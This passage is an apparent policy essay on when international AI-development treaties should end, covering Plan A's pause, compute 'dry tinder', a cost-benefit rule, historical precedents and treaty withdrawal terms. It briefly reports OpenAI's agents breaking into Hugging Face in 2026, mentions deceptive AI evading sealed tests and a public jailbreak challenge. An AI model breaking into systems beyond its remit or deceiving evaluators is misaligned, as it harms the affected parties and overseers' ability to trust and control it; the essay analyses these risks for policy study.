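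The general result is more reliable than the dates. If compute keeps growing during a pause, someone who cheats can catch up sooner even though nothing visible has changed. Under a treaty that also froze the number and quality of chips, the window in his model would start at more than 12 months and not shrink.

In the model, the agreement ends because protection has become too expensive, even though both governments still judge the danger exactly as they did at the start. Cheaper inspections could prevent this, but reminding the public about AI risk would not, because the model has no voters and neither government has forgotten the danger.

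### The dispute over an indefinite pause

A complete halt with no planned end, which Plan A's writers call Plan S, would avoid building ever more powerful systems under the agreement. They are sympathetic to it but expect it to fail. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes them on the START treaties, which collapsed after thirty years. If an AI agreement also collapsed, the race would resume. They would rather restart development early, under good conditions, than later during a crisis. They also think a longer halt would give a secret project more time to succeed.

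They say Plan S is better for someone who thinks the deal would be stable and that more capable AIs would either do little for safety or add too much risk. They think the best versions of Plan S would stop development for several years so the world could work out a safe path, and then resume it. These versions are quite close to Plan A.

The START comparison gives their argument only limited support. It suggests that an AI treaty would eventually end, but thirty years is almost three times as long as Plan A needs. One of the plan's writers is much more pessimistic, estimating a roughly 35 to 40 per cent risk that an international slowdown collapses or becomes badly impaired within five years. If that risk stayed constant, Plan A would have only about a 36 per cent chance of lasting eleven years intact. Collapse is therefore a problem for Plan A as well, and the important question is how dangerous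 the world would be when it happened.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, argues that Plan A could make a collapse much worse. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures for studying fire. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous would also be public, so a cheat could start using them at once.

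Kokotajlo accepts that this is a serious problem. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a renewed race might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as it would have had without the deal. This is why Plan A puts each side's new data centres where its rival can destroy them if the agreement ends.

Davidson has three doubts about this safeguard. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. The cheating country might have troops ready to defend its data centres. His greatest worry is that the other country would choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would work against this plan, because China might leave American data centres alone to save its own. To keep the US from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

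A government would do that only if it was still convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was intolerably dangerous. Davidson notes that presidents change and that public support for a pause may fade. Plan A's safeguard would therefore be least reliable after a long quiet period, when there would also be the most compute to destroy.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to Plan A for a different reason. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be to back away from building superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that people would be unlikely to listen. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence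 that persuades leaders to switch to a full halt.

If Soares is right that AI would help little with alignment, the case for letting capabilities rise is very weak, since doing so would add danger and bring little safety. If the AIs could solve alignment by 2040, Plan A might remove the latent danger before the deal could fail. If alignment remained unsolved, the plan's pause could also become an indefinite halt, but with far more chips and far more capable AIs than a halt begun in 2030.

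Some readers of the plan have suggested destroying the most advanced chip factories, so that any later race would have to start slowly. One reply was that this would make secret projects more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips matters little when everyone else has many millions, but it could be decisive in a world that had stopped making them.

Davidson leans towards the less drastic approach of banning new chip factories and data centres but letting AI software improve slowly. This would leave much less compute for a renewed race. One drawback is that better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Another is that large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow.

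He is unsure which approach is safer, but he would start by limiting hardware because that choice is easier to reverse. If the software proved too hard to understand, governments could allow more data centres, though building them would take time. A government that had built them first would have to persuade people to destroy some of the world's most valuable machines, possibly after years without trouble.

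## When ending controls is the right decision

After ten quiet years, an official could argue that an AI treaty had worked and should therefore continue. He could say the same after fifty years or two hundred, and if a disaster did happen, he could argue that the treaty had been too weak. No outcome would ever give him a reason to end it, and the same argument could justify spending on protection against a danger that didn't exist.

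An official who defends controls can easily answer doubters with the preparedness paradox, saying that the controls seem unnecessary only because they worked. Sometimes that is true, but a quiet period can't prove it. Supporters of controls should therefore be able to say what evidence would change their minds, and when the burden of the controls would outweigh the protection.

### Comparing the cost with the risk

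A simple rule is to keep a control for another year if:

C < p × r × L

C is the yearly cost of the control, including any harm it does. L is the loss from a disaster. p is the chance that the danger is real and the control works against it, and r is how much the control lowers the yearly chance of disaster in that case. In the earlier example of the inspector, the auditor and the voter, working controls lowered that chance from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, so r is 19 percentage points.

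| Person | p after ten quiet years | Yearly risk removed | If the cost is 5% of the loss | If the cost is 12% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 47% | About 9% | Keep | End |
| Auditor | 30% | About 6% | Keep | End |
| Voter | 10% | About 2% | End | End |

At the lower cost, the treaty is worth keeping, but the voter would end it because she has forgotten what the controls were doing. At the higher cost, even the inspector should end it, although she remembers what they were doing and thinks there is a nearly even chance that the danger is real.

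The rule also helps to answer the official who would keep controls forever. At a cost of 5 per cent of the loss, the treaty is worth keeping only while p is above about 26 per cent. If the inspector relied only on the absence of incidents, her estimate would take about 102 years to fall to that figure. A clean result in the sealed test described earlier would lower it to 23 per cent immediately, and she should then end the treaty. So evidence could justify ending the controls, provided that someone collects it. Like the tiger official, an inspectorate that never ran such tests, or blamed every clean result on a deceptive AI, could never be proved wrong.

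### When nobody could undo the loss

If the disaster would kill everyone, L is so large that ordinary costs hardly matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, which makes extinction a loss of $8,000 trillion. The voter's 2 per cent a year would then be worth about $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, so even she should keep the treaty. If the treaty cost $2 trillion a year, she should end it only if she put p below about 1 in 760.

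Counting future generations makes the possible loss larger still, but the calculation stops being useful if the loss becomes unlimited, because it would then justify any control against any danger with a chance above zero. The man who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider could have defended his lawsuit this way, no matter how many physicists told him he was wrong. A large possible loss is a good reason to investigate a danger carefully, but it can't replace evidence that the danger exists.

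Controls can also cause irreversible harm. A police force able to find every hidden chip might help a dictator stay in power for generations. People could die waiting for a drug that stronger AI would have found. These losses belong in C, and some are as hard to quantify as extinction.

Irreversibility matters for smaller disasters too, because a government that ends its controls may be unable to restore them. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be worth paying to delay an irreversible decision when useful information is expected. Suppose the controls cost 10 per cent of the loss a year, slightly more than the 9 per cent the inspector thinks they save, and the results of the sealed test will arrive in a year. Waiting for them costs her about 1 per cent of the loss. But there is a 38 per cent chance that the test will reveal dangerous behaviour and raise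 her estimate to 86 per cent. The controls would then save about 16 per cent a year, well above their cost, so she should wait.

If nobody is running a test, though, she has nothing to wait for and should end the controls now.

### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s biologists restricted their own research because of a danger nobody had seen, investigated the danger, and then loosened the rules. Recombinant DNA is a technique for moving genes from one species into another, first reported in 1972. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students wanted to know whether the viral DNA would multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack called Berg in June 1971 to object.

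In July 1974 Berg and other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments because they worried that harmless microbes might become resistant to antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that every laboratory complied.

The following February, about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. They had very little data. They agreed to resume most experiments under strict precautions, and only four or five voted against, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they also adopted the principle that precautions should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The rules were supposed to become lighter if the estimated risk fell.

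The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical security. The lowest level allowed work in an ordinary hospital laboratory, while the highest required scientists to handle everything through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Many experiments also had to use bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, such as a strain that needed nutrients unavailable in nature.

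Several kinds of evidence counted against the danger. Specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12, the *E. coli* strain most laboratories used, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Biologists also learned that species exchange genes in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed.

The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH put its DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some other preparations of the DNA caused infections or tumours, though far less readily than the virus itself.

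Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the results gave more cause for concern than officials had admitted. Grist, an environmental magazine, reports that the historian Susan Wright later found the transcript of a 1976 planning meeting. Some of the virologists there preferred to test weakened bacteria partly because a harsher test might lead to regulation, and one called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". *Science* published the experiments in 1979, although Grist claims that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The criticism of the design is stronger, because testing weak bacteria can't establish that hardier ones are safe, although most researchers were using a weak strain anyway.

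The NIH had already begun to loosen its rules in December 1978. It lowered the security level for most experiments and exempted those it considered least dangerous, as Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. From then on, anyone could propose a change, and the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments.

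Scientists who wanted to do the research played a large part in judging whether it was safe, just as OpenAI judged its own repairs in 2026. But they did not decide alone, because the NIH invited public comment and held a hearing before the first loosening. It also expanded its advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, ethics or public health.

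Berg and Singer report that by 1995 scientists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. This is much better evidence for ending controls than ten years without an incident under an AI treaty would be, because most of those experiments were no longer subject to the rules. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the rules, warns that nobody should use this later record to judge the original precautions. He is right, because the scientists at Asilomar couldn't have known how the experiments would turn out. Berg took a similar view in 1977, telling an interviewer that speaking out had been right "in that time and place", according to Distillations.

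LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the advisory committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the precautions delayed the research by two or three years at most. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough. Some of the organisers of Asilomar later supported proposals to abolish the committee they had asked for. The NIH kept the committee but relaxed the guidelines further.

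AI regulators could copy the gradual loosening, starting with the work that seems least dangerous. Copying the polyoma test would be much harder. Rowe and Martin could create the organism people feared, give it to mice, and destroy it afterwards, but a superintelligence might escape during such a test.

### *Shelby County v. Holder*

Americans still disagree about whether a different control ended too soon. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a history of racial discrimination, mostly in the South, to get federal permission before changing their voting rules. This requirement, called preclearance, let officials block a discriminatory rule before it affected an election. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down the formula that determined which places needed preclearance. The case did not involve a separate, nationwide ban on discriminatory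 voting rules.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the South had changed and that Congress was relying on decades-old facts. In 1965 only 6.7 per cent of eligible Black residents of Mississippi were registered to vote, compared with 69.9 per cent of white residents. By 2004 the figures were 76.1 per cent for Black residents and 72.3 per cent for white residents. Federal officials had objected to 14.2 per cent of proposed changes to voting rules in the first decade of preclearance, but to only 0.16 per cent in the decade before Congress renewed it in 2006. Roberts accepted that discrimination still existed but thought it no longer justified treating some states differently from others.

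Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that preclearance was itself one of the current conditions. She wrote that ending it while it was still stopping discriminatory changes was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

On its own, Ginsburg's comparison could justify keeping any control forever. She avoided this problem by giving evidence that the danger remained. Reed College's *Ginsburg, Dissenting* calculates from her figures that the Justice Department dealt with more than 1,500 discriminatory practices in 22 years, more than one a week. The low rate of objections could mean that states had stopped wanting to discriminate, or that they had stopped proposing rules they expected officials to block. But if the danger had passed, it is hard to explain why officials still caught so many bad proposals.

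Some of what the controls had blocked returned quickly. Texas announced within 24 hours of the ruling that it would enforce a voter photo ID law, as the National Constitution Center's *Shelby County v. Holder* notes. A federal court had refused to preclear the law in 2012, and courts later found that it discriminated against Black and Hispanic voters.

Researchers disagree more about the effect on voting:

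- Catalina Feder and Michael Miller (2020) found that places formerly under preclearance removed more people from their voter rolls after the ruling, raising their removal rates by between 1.5 and 4.5 percentage points.
- Kyle Raze (2022) found no evidence that the ruling widened the gap between Black and white turnout in the following elections.
- Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White also found little sign of a fall in minority participation, and suggested that campaigns to mobilise voters may have offset new restrictions.
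- Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange (2024), at the Brennan Center for Justice, which supports restoring preclearance, found that the racial gap in turnout had grown almost twice as fast in formerly covered areas as in similar places elsewhere.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A county can remove voters from its rolls while activists persuade others to turn out. The Brennan Center's study also ran until 2022, long enough to include effects that earlier work might have missed. Turnout is also an incomplete measure of harm. If volunteers had to spend months helping people obtain documents, the restriction did harm even if everyone still voted.

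Ginsburg seems to have been right that some of the danger remained, but that doesn't settle whether the ruling was right, because much of the disagreement is about the burdens of protection. *Justice Ginsburg's Umbrella* (2014) describes an increasingly common view that anti-discrimination law gives its beneficiaries more than they would have had without any discrimination. People who hold this view can accept that discrimination persists and still want less protection against it. There is also no agreed way to put a number on equal treatment of the states or the right to vote.

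The Court left Congress free to write a new formula, which could have kept preclearance wherever the recent evidence was worst. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in 2021, but the Senate did not. If ending an AI treaty turned out to be a mistake, restoring it might be equally hard, even if every government kept the legal power to do so.

### Emergency powers and exaggerated threats

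The fourth premise is that governments dismantle controls once support has gone, but the American economist Robert Higgs worried about the opposite. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that governments take new powers during wars and depressions and afterwards give up only some of them. He compared this to a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction. Officials acquire jobs that depend on the new powers, some businesses learn to profit from them, and the public comes to see them as normal. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the Second World War, and employers still do this today.

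Governments don't always keep the powers they adopt in response to a danger once it has passed. The United States stopped rationing petrol in 1945, and CoCom, which coordinated Western controls on exports to the Communist bloc, closed soon after the Cold War. Powers seem more likely to survive when officials find them useful or an organised group gains from them, and Swaziland's malaria programme had neither kind of support.

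If an AI treaty decayed, police might keep their powers to monitor researchers and search for chips, because they could also use those powers against other people. Governments might meanwhile cut the expensive technical tests that only AI safety required. Citizens would then lose much of their privacy and get little protection in return. Anyone who expects this has a reason to oppose strict controls from the start, even if the danger is real.

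In *Overblown* (2006), the political scientist John Mueller argued that politicians, journalists and security experts had greatly exaggerated the threat of terrorism, and that an American was more likely to drown in the bath than to die in a terrorist attack. By 2011, annual spending on homeland security was about $75 billion higher than in 2001. Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated that year that, to prevent enough damage to justify its cost, the extra spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, or more than four a day.

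Mueller considered the number of attacks, but he also studied the plots that the authorities had uncovered and found that most of the plotters were incompetent. This is much better evidence than a year with few attacks, which supporters of the spending could attribute to the security itself. It still isn't perfect, because the police may catch incompetent plotters more easily than capable ones.

An AI inspectorate would also have reasons to exaggerate the danger, since its budget would depend on how serious the danger seemed. AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate it and to play it down. Frightening warnings can advertise how powerful a product is or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, while reassuring statements can prevent regulation altogether. If someone gains from a warning, that is a good reason to check it, but the warning may still be true. Mueller's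 bathtub comparison also applies poorly to AI, because people have centuries of experience with terrorism and none with superintelligence.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case against drastic AI controls is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform society, but over decades, and people can stay in control of it.

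Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a technology from putting it to use. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect companies to try an AI system on minor tasks before using it for important ones, and to shut down and redesign a system that behaves badly. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and think that better AI will also help people detect it.

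If they are right, limiting powerful AI to a few organisations could do more harm than good. Many businesses would rely on the same few models, so one flaw could expose all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access that safety work requires. Society might also neglect other defences and be unprepared if someone leaked a model. As training became cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits.

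These harms could change the decision even for someone still worried about AI. If they raised the treaty's burden from 5 to 10 per cent of the loss, it would exceed the 9 per cent the inspector thinks the treaty saves. She should then end the treaty, even though she still gives the danger a 47 per cent chance of being real.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the decision rule. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating this principle. They prefer policies that would do little harm if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

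The numbers in the example are invented, so this criticism of them is fair. But a government still has to decide whether to end a treaty, and if it does end it, it is betting that p is low enough, whether or not it has estimated the danger. The rule at least shows how low p has to be, and people may be able to agree on whether p is above or below 26 per cent even if they can't agree on a more precise estimate.

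Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between two kinds of uncertainty is more useful. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and further measurements removed the doubt. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment resembles the asteroid, since research may reveal whether the danger is real. If so, a treaty ought to include generous funding for that research, because an answer could either allow the treaty to end early or justify keeping it.

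Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes whether AI is normal technology as a fundamental question. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mostly attack its claim that change will be slow. Scott Alexander argued in 2025 that people were already using chatbots for work in fields such as medicine and law without waiting for the careful approval the essay describes. A 2026 forum post, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't make the essay wrong.

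The incidents of 2026 are a more serious problem for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the company had trusted them with anything important. OpenAI paused and made repairs, as the essay would lead one to expect, but this was not enough. The incidents show that waiting to see how a system behaves in minor tasks may mean acting too late to prevent harm, though they don't show that AI could escape human control permanently.

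Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals could backfire. Releasing powerful models openly would help prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but it would also make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend releasing models cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can undo a release once a model's files are public. So a government that accepted most of their argument could still lift its limit on open release last, after relaxing its rules on training and seeing what the new models could do.

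## Treaty and legal terms that affect how long controls last

A government that has lost interest in an AI treaty may not care enough to either end it or renew it. Doing nothing ends the controls if the treaty expires on a fixed date, but keeps them if the treaty continues until someone objects. A treaty written to continue by default can therefore preserve controls through some years of weak support, although it can't stop a powerful country that is determined to leave.

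### When a treaty has no exit terms

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for ending treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 54, members can end a treaty in whatever way its text allows, or at any time if they all consent. The members of a treaty on AI controls could therefore agree to end it even if its text said the controls were permanent.

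Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can leave a treaty that has no exit terms only if the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The country must also give at least 12 months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit terms. The United Nations replied that it could leave only if every other member agreed. North Korea formally remained a member, but this did little to protect its prisoners.

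Article 62 lets a country leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the members did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A government that had merely stopped fearing AI would have a poor case, because its obligations under the treaty would be the same as before. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar plea from Hungary, which wanted to abandon a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977. Communism had fallen and the dams looked less profitable, but the court did not consider these changes radical enough. Finke thinks Article 62 would be more likely to apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the treaty's members.

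### Waiting periods and notice periods

Few treaties leave the matter to these general rules. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 per cent of the agreements in her sample let members withdraw. Escape clauses, which temporarily excuse a member from an obligation without requiring it to leave, appeared in 19 per cent. An AI treaty could use one to let a country train a single large model for vaccine research under supervision, which would remove one reason to quit. Only about 6 per cent of the agreements had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

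A treaty's withdrawal clause can delay departures with a waiting period, which bars members from leaving in the treaty's first years, or a notice period, which makes them wait between announcing their withdrawal and leaving. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found that notice periods tend to be longer where members are tempted to cheat. Later work by Koremenos, cited in Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019), found that waiting periods tend to be longer where governments have a commitment problem, meaning that they may later want a different policy from the one they want today. Fading support for AI controls is a commitment problem, so a long waiting period would be the usual remedy.

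The Paris Agreement on climate change barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and the notice itself took another year. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden won and rejoined, so the country was out for just 107 days (Huikuri 2023). The three-year wait did not apply again when Trump returned to office in January 2025. He had to give only one year's notice, and the United States left again in January 2026.

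Trump said in 2017 that his government would immediately stop carrying out the Paris Agreement, more than three years before the United States could leave it. An exit clause can delay a country's departure from a treaty without making the country comply in the meantime. Under an AI treaty, a president waiting out the notice period could tell regulators to stop enforcing the limits on American companies.

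A delay can still give other institutions time to act. Helfer describes how South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice in March 2017. American presidents have usually left treaties without asking Congress, but in 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding any president to leave NATO without the approval of the Senate or of Congress as a whole. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, though nobody has tested the NATO law in court.

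### The Washington Naval Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936. It would continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice, which would end it for all five.

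On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it at the earliest date allowed. Its navy wanted equality with Britain and America, and Japan had already seized Manchuria, so the treaty ended because of rivalry, not because anyone had forgotten about war. The notice period gave the other members time to prepare. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired.

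The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect on 5 March 1970. Some governments without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, had been unwilling to renounce them forever. Article X therefore required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties would decide for all of them whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not choose to let it lapse immediately.

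The members met in New York in April 1995 and on 11 May extended the treaty indefinitely, without a formal vote because a majority was clearly in favour. The Cold War was over and the public worried much less about nuclear war than it had ten years earlier, so the extension is an encouraging precedent for keeping controls after fear has faded. The precedent is imperfect, though, because governments had recently discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme and were alarmed about North Korea.

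In return for the extension, countries without nuclear weapons obtained stronger reviews of the treaty, a set of disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Once the treaty was permanent, they could no longer threaten to let it expire if the nuclear powers ignored these promises. The zone still doesn't exist, and a dispute over it caused the treaty's 2015 review conference to fail.

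One country could end the Washington treaty for every member, but no single country could do that to the NPT. If the NPT had contained the Washington treaty's clause, North Korea could have ended it for everyone. A majority vote like the NPT's would have let the other four Washington members keep their treaty in force in 1936 despite Japan's opposition, but Japan would probably have built its battleships anyway. An AI treaty should therefore be able to survive the loss of an ordinary member, but no voting rule would save it if the United States or China decided to leave.

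North Korea also exposed a weakness in the NPT's withdrawal clause. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it resumed its withdrawal and said that only one more day of notice was needed. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, a government that had tired of the controls could always find some event to cite, and nobody could overrule it. Ten uneventful years would not obviously count as an extraordinary event, but the government could cite something else.

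### Finke's relaxation conditions

None of the treaties Finke surveyed contains a test that, once met, would end the whole treaty. He therefore compared seven ways to decide when an AI treaty should loosen its limits, and rated them on four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability is how easily members could agree that it had been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves each country to change its mind, and precedent is how well similar terms have worked before.

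| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the treaty contains no condition for loosening | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one country withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project under joint control | Medium | High | Low | Low |
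| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to a later decision | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

(His text is less generous than his table about treaties with no condition, calling their precedent low.)

Finke considers accuracy most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He doesn't add up scores, but a rough total can be made by counting low, medium and high as 0, 1 and 2 and weighting the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order. Progress in preparedness then comes first with 13 points and an absence of incidents second with 11. If an absence of incidents had the "low" accuracy rating it deserves, it would fall to 7 points, tied for last with extraordinary events.

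Preparedness is the best of these conditions but the hardest to write into a treaty. Members could ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen far enough, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be less cautious. A more specific test could be easier to agree on but still mislead members into loosening a treaty's limits too soon. Finke describes an AI system whose developers paid testers to try to get harmful answers out of it. After 3,000 hours, no tester had got such answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

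He therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would take effect immediately, and the agreement would run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

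Finke chose four months because a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement by then to stay ahead. Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile in the sample that Koremenos and Nau studied. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

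### If support has faded by year five

Suppose the agreement starts in 2029, five quiet years follow, and by 2034 few voters in the member countries care about it. Under Finke's terms, an American president who wanted to end it could easily do so by rejecting each proposed condition as too strict, declining the two-year extension, and letting the agreement expire. The president would not have to give notice, cite an extraordinary event or argue in public that superintelligence was safe. New START lapsed in much the same way, after Washington apparently never formally answered a Russian offer to keep its limits for another year.

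Even without a hostile president, unanimous agreement would be difficult. Finke assumes the members are the NATO countries and China, 33 in all. If each had a 95 per cent chance of supporting an extension and decided independently, all 33 would agree only 18 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>33</sup> is about 0.18). Real governments influence each other, so the true figure would be higher, but a single reluctant member could still demand concessions. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the next phase, which would help.

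Finke himself warns that if developers expected a treaty to lapse, they could spend its last year preparing to expand, as Britain did with its battleships. He also warns that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal decision.

A deadline does have one advantage, since governments often settle hard questions only when time is running out. If the members agreed in the fifth year on good, clear conditions for ending the agreement, it could continue, and officials would find it harder to defend the controls forever. But this depends on governments wanting a deal in year five about as much as they did in year one. If they didn't, the agreement would end after less than half of the eleven years that Plan A needs.

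Legislators face the same choice when they write domestic laws. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. Polls in 2004 showed that most Americans wanted to keep the ban, but Congress did not renew it, and it expired that September. If the ban had been written without an end date, its opponents would have needed enough votes to repeal it.

The main alternative is to let the AI agreement continue unless its members decide otherwise:

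| Situation in year five | If the default is expiry | If the default is continuation |
|---|---|---|
| All members want to keep the limits | They renew them | The limits continue |
| Members can't agree | The limits end | The limits continue |
| Governments are busy with something else | The limits end | The limits continue, though funding may shrink |
| The United States or China is determined to leave | The limits end | The limits end after the notice period |
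| The danger really has gone | The limits end | The limits continue until members act |

Whether an agreement expires or continues by default could greatly affect its chance of surviving. Suppose the United States and China are the only parties, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of wanting to continue. If the agreement expires by default, both must want to renew it, so it has a 36 per cent chance of surviving. If it continues by default and neither party has a right to withdraw, it ends only if both want it to, so its chance of surviving rises to 84 per cent.

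Most real treaties would fall between these figures because their members can withdraw. If half of the governments that wanted to leave cared enough to give notice, each country would have an 80 per cent chance of staying, and the agreement would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving. The increase from 36 to 64 per cent comes entirely from governments that would let the treaty lapse but would not bother to leave it, and fading support would probably produce many of these.

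Continuation has the opposite fault, because if researchers had solved alignment in the fourth year, useless limits could stay in place simply because nobody made the effort to remove them. Members could reduce this risk by requiring a full review every few years, with sealed tests of new models and a published estimate of the costs. The treaty would continue between reviews, and at any review a majority that included both the United States and China could loosen or end the limits. This would resemble the NPT's 1995 conference, except that members could also choose to end the treaty.

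### Staged release and snapback

Governments can choose staged release, in which they loosen the limits step by step and keep monitoring throughout. Finke expects an AI treaty to end this way, through gradual increases in the permitted amount of training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make such steps fairly easy, because its limits could change after it took effect and the Executive Council governing it would initially consist only of the United States and China. This arrangement would also let the two governments loosen the limits too fast if they were impatient.

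Raising the limit may allow a larger gain in ability than the increase suggests, because algorithms also improve. Suppose the council raises the limit tenfold after two years. If better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three a year, the most capable permitted model would match one that once needed 90 times the old limit (10 × 3<sup>2</sup>). Even if restrictions on research had slowed the rate to 1.5 a year, it would match one that needed 22.5 times the old limit. The council would have to account for progress in algorithms when deciding how far to raise the limit.

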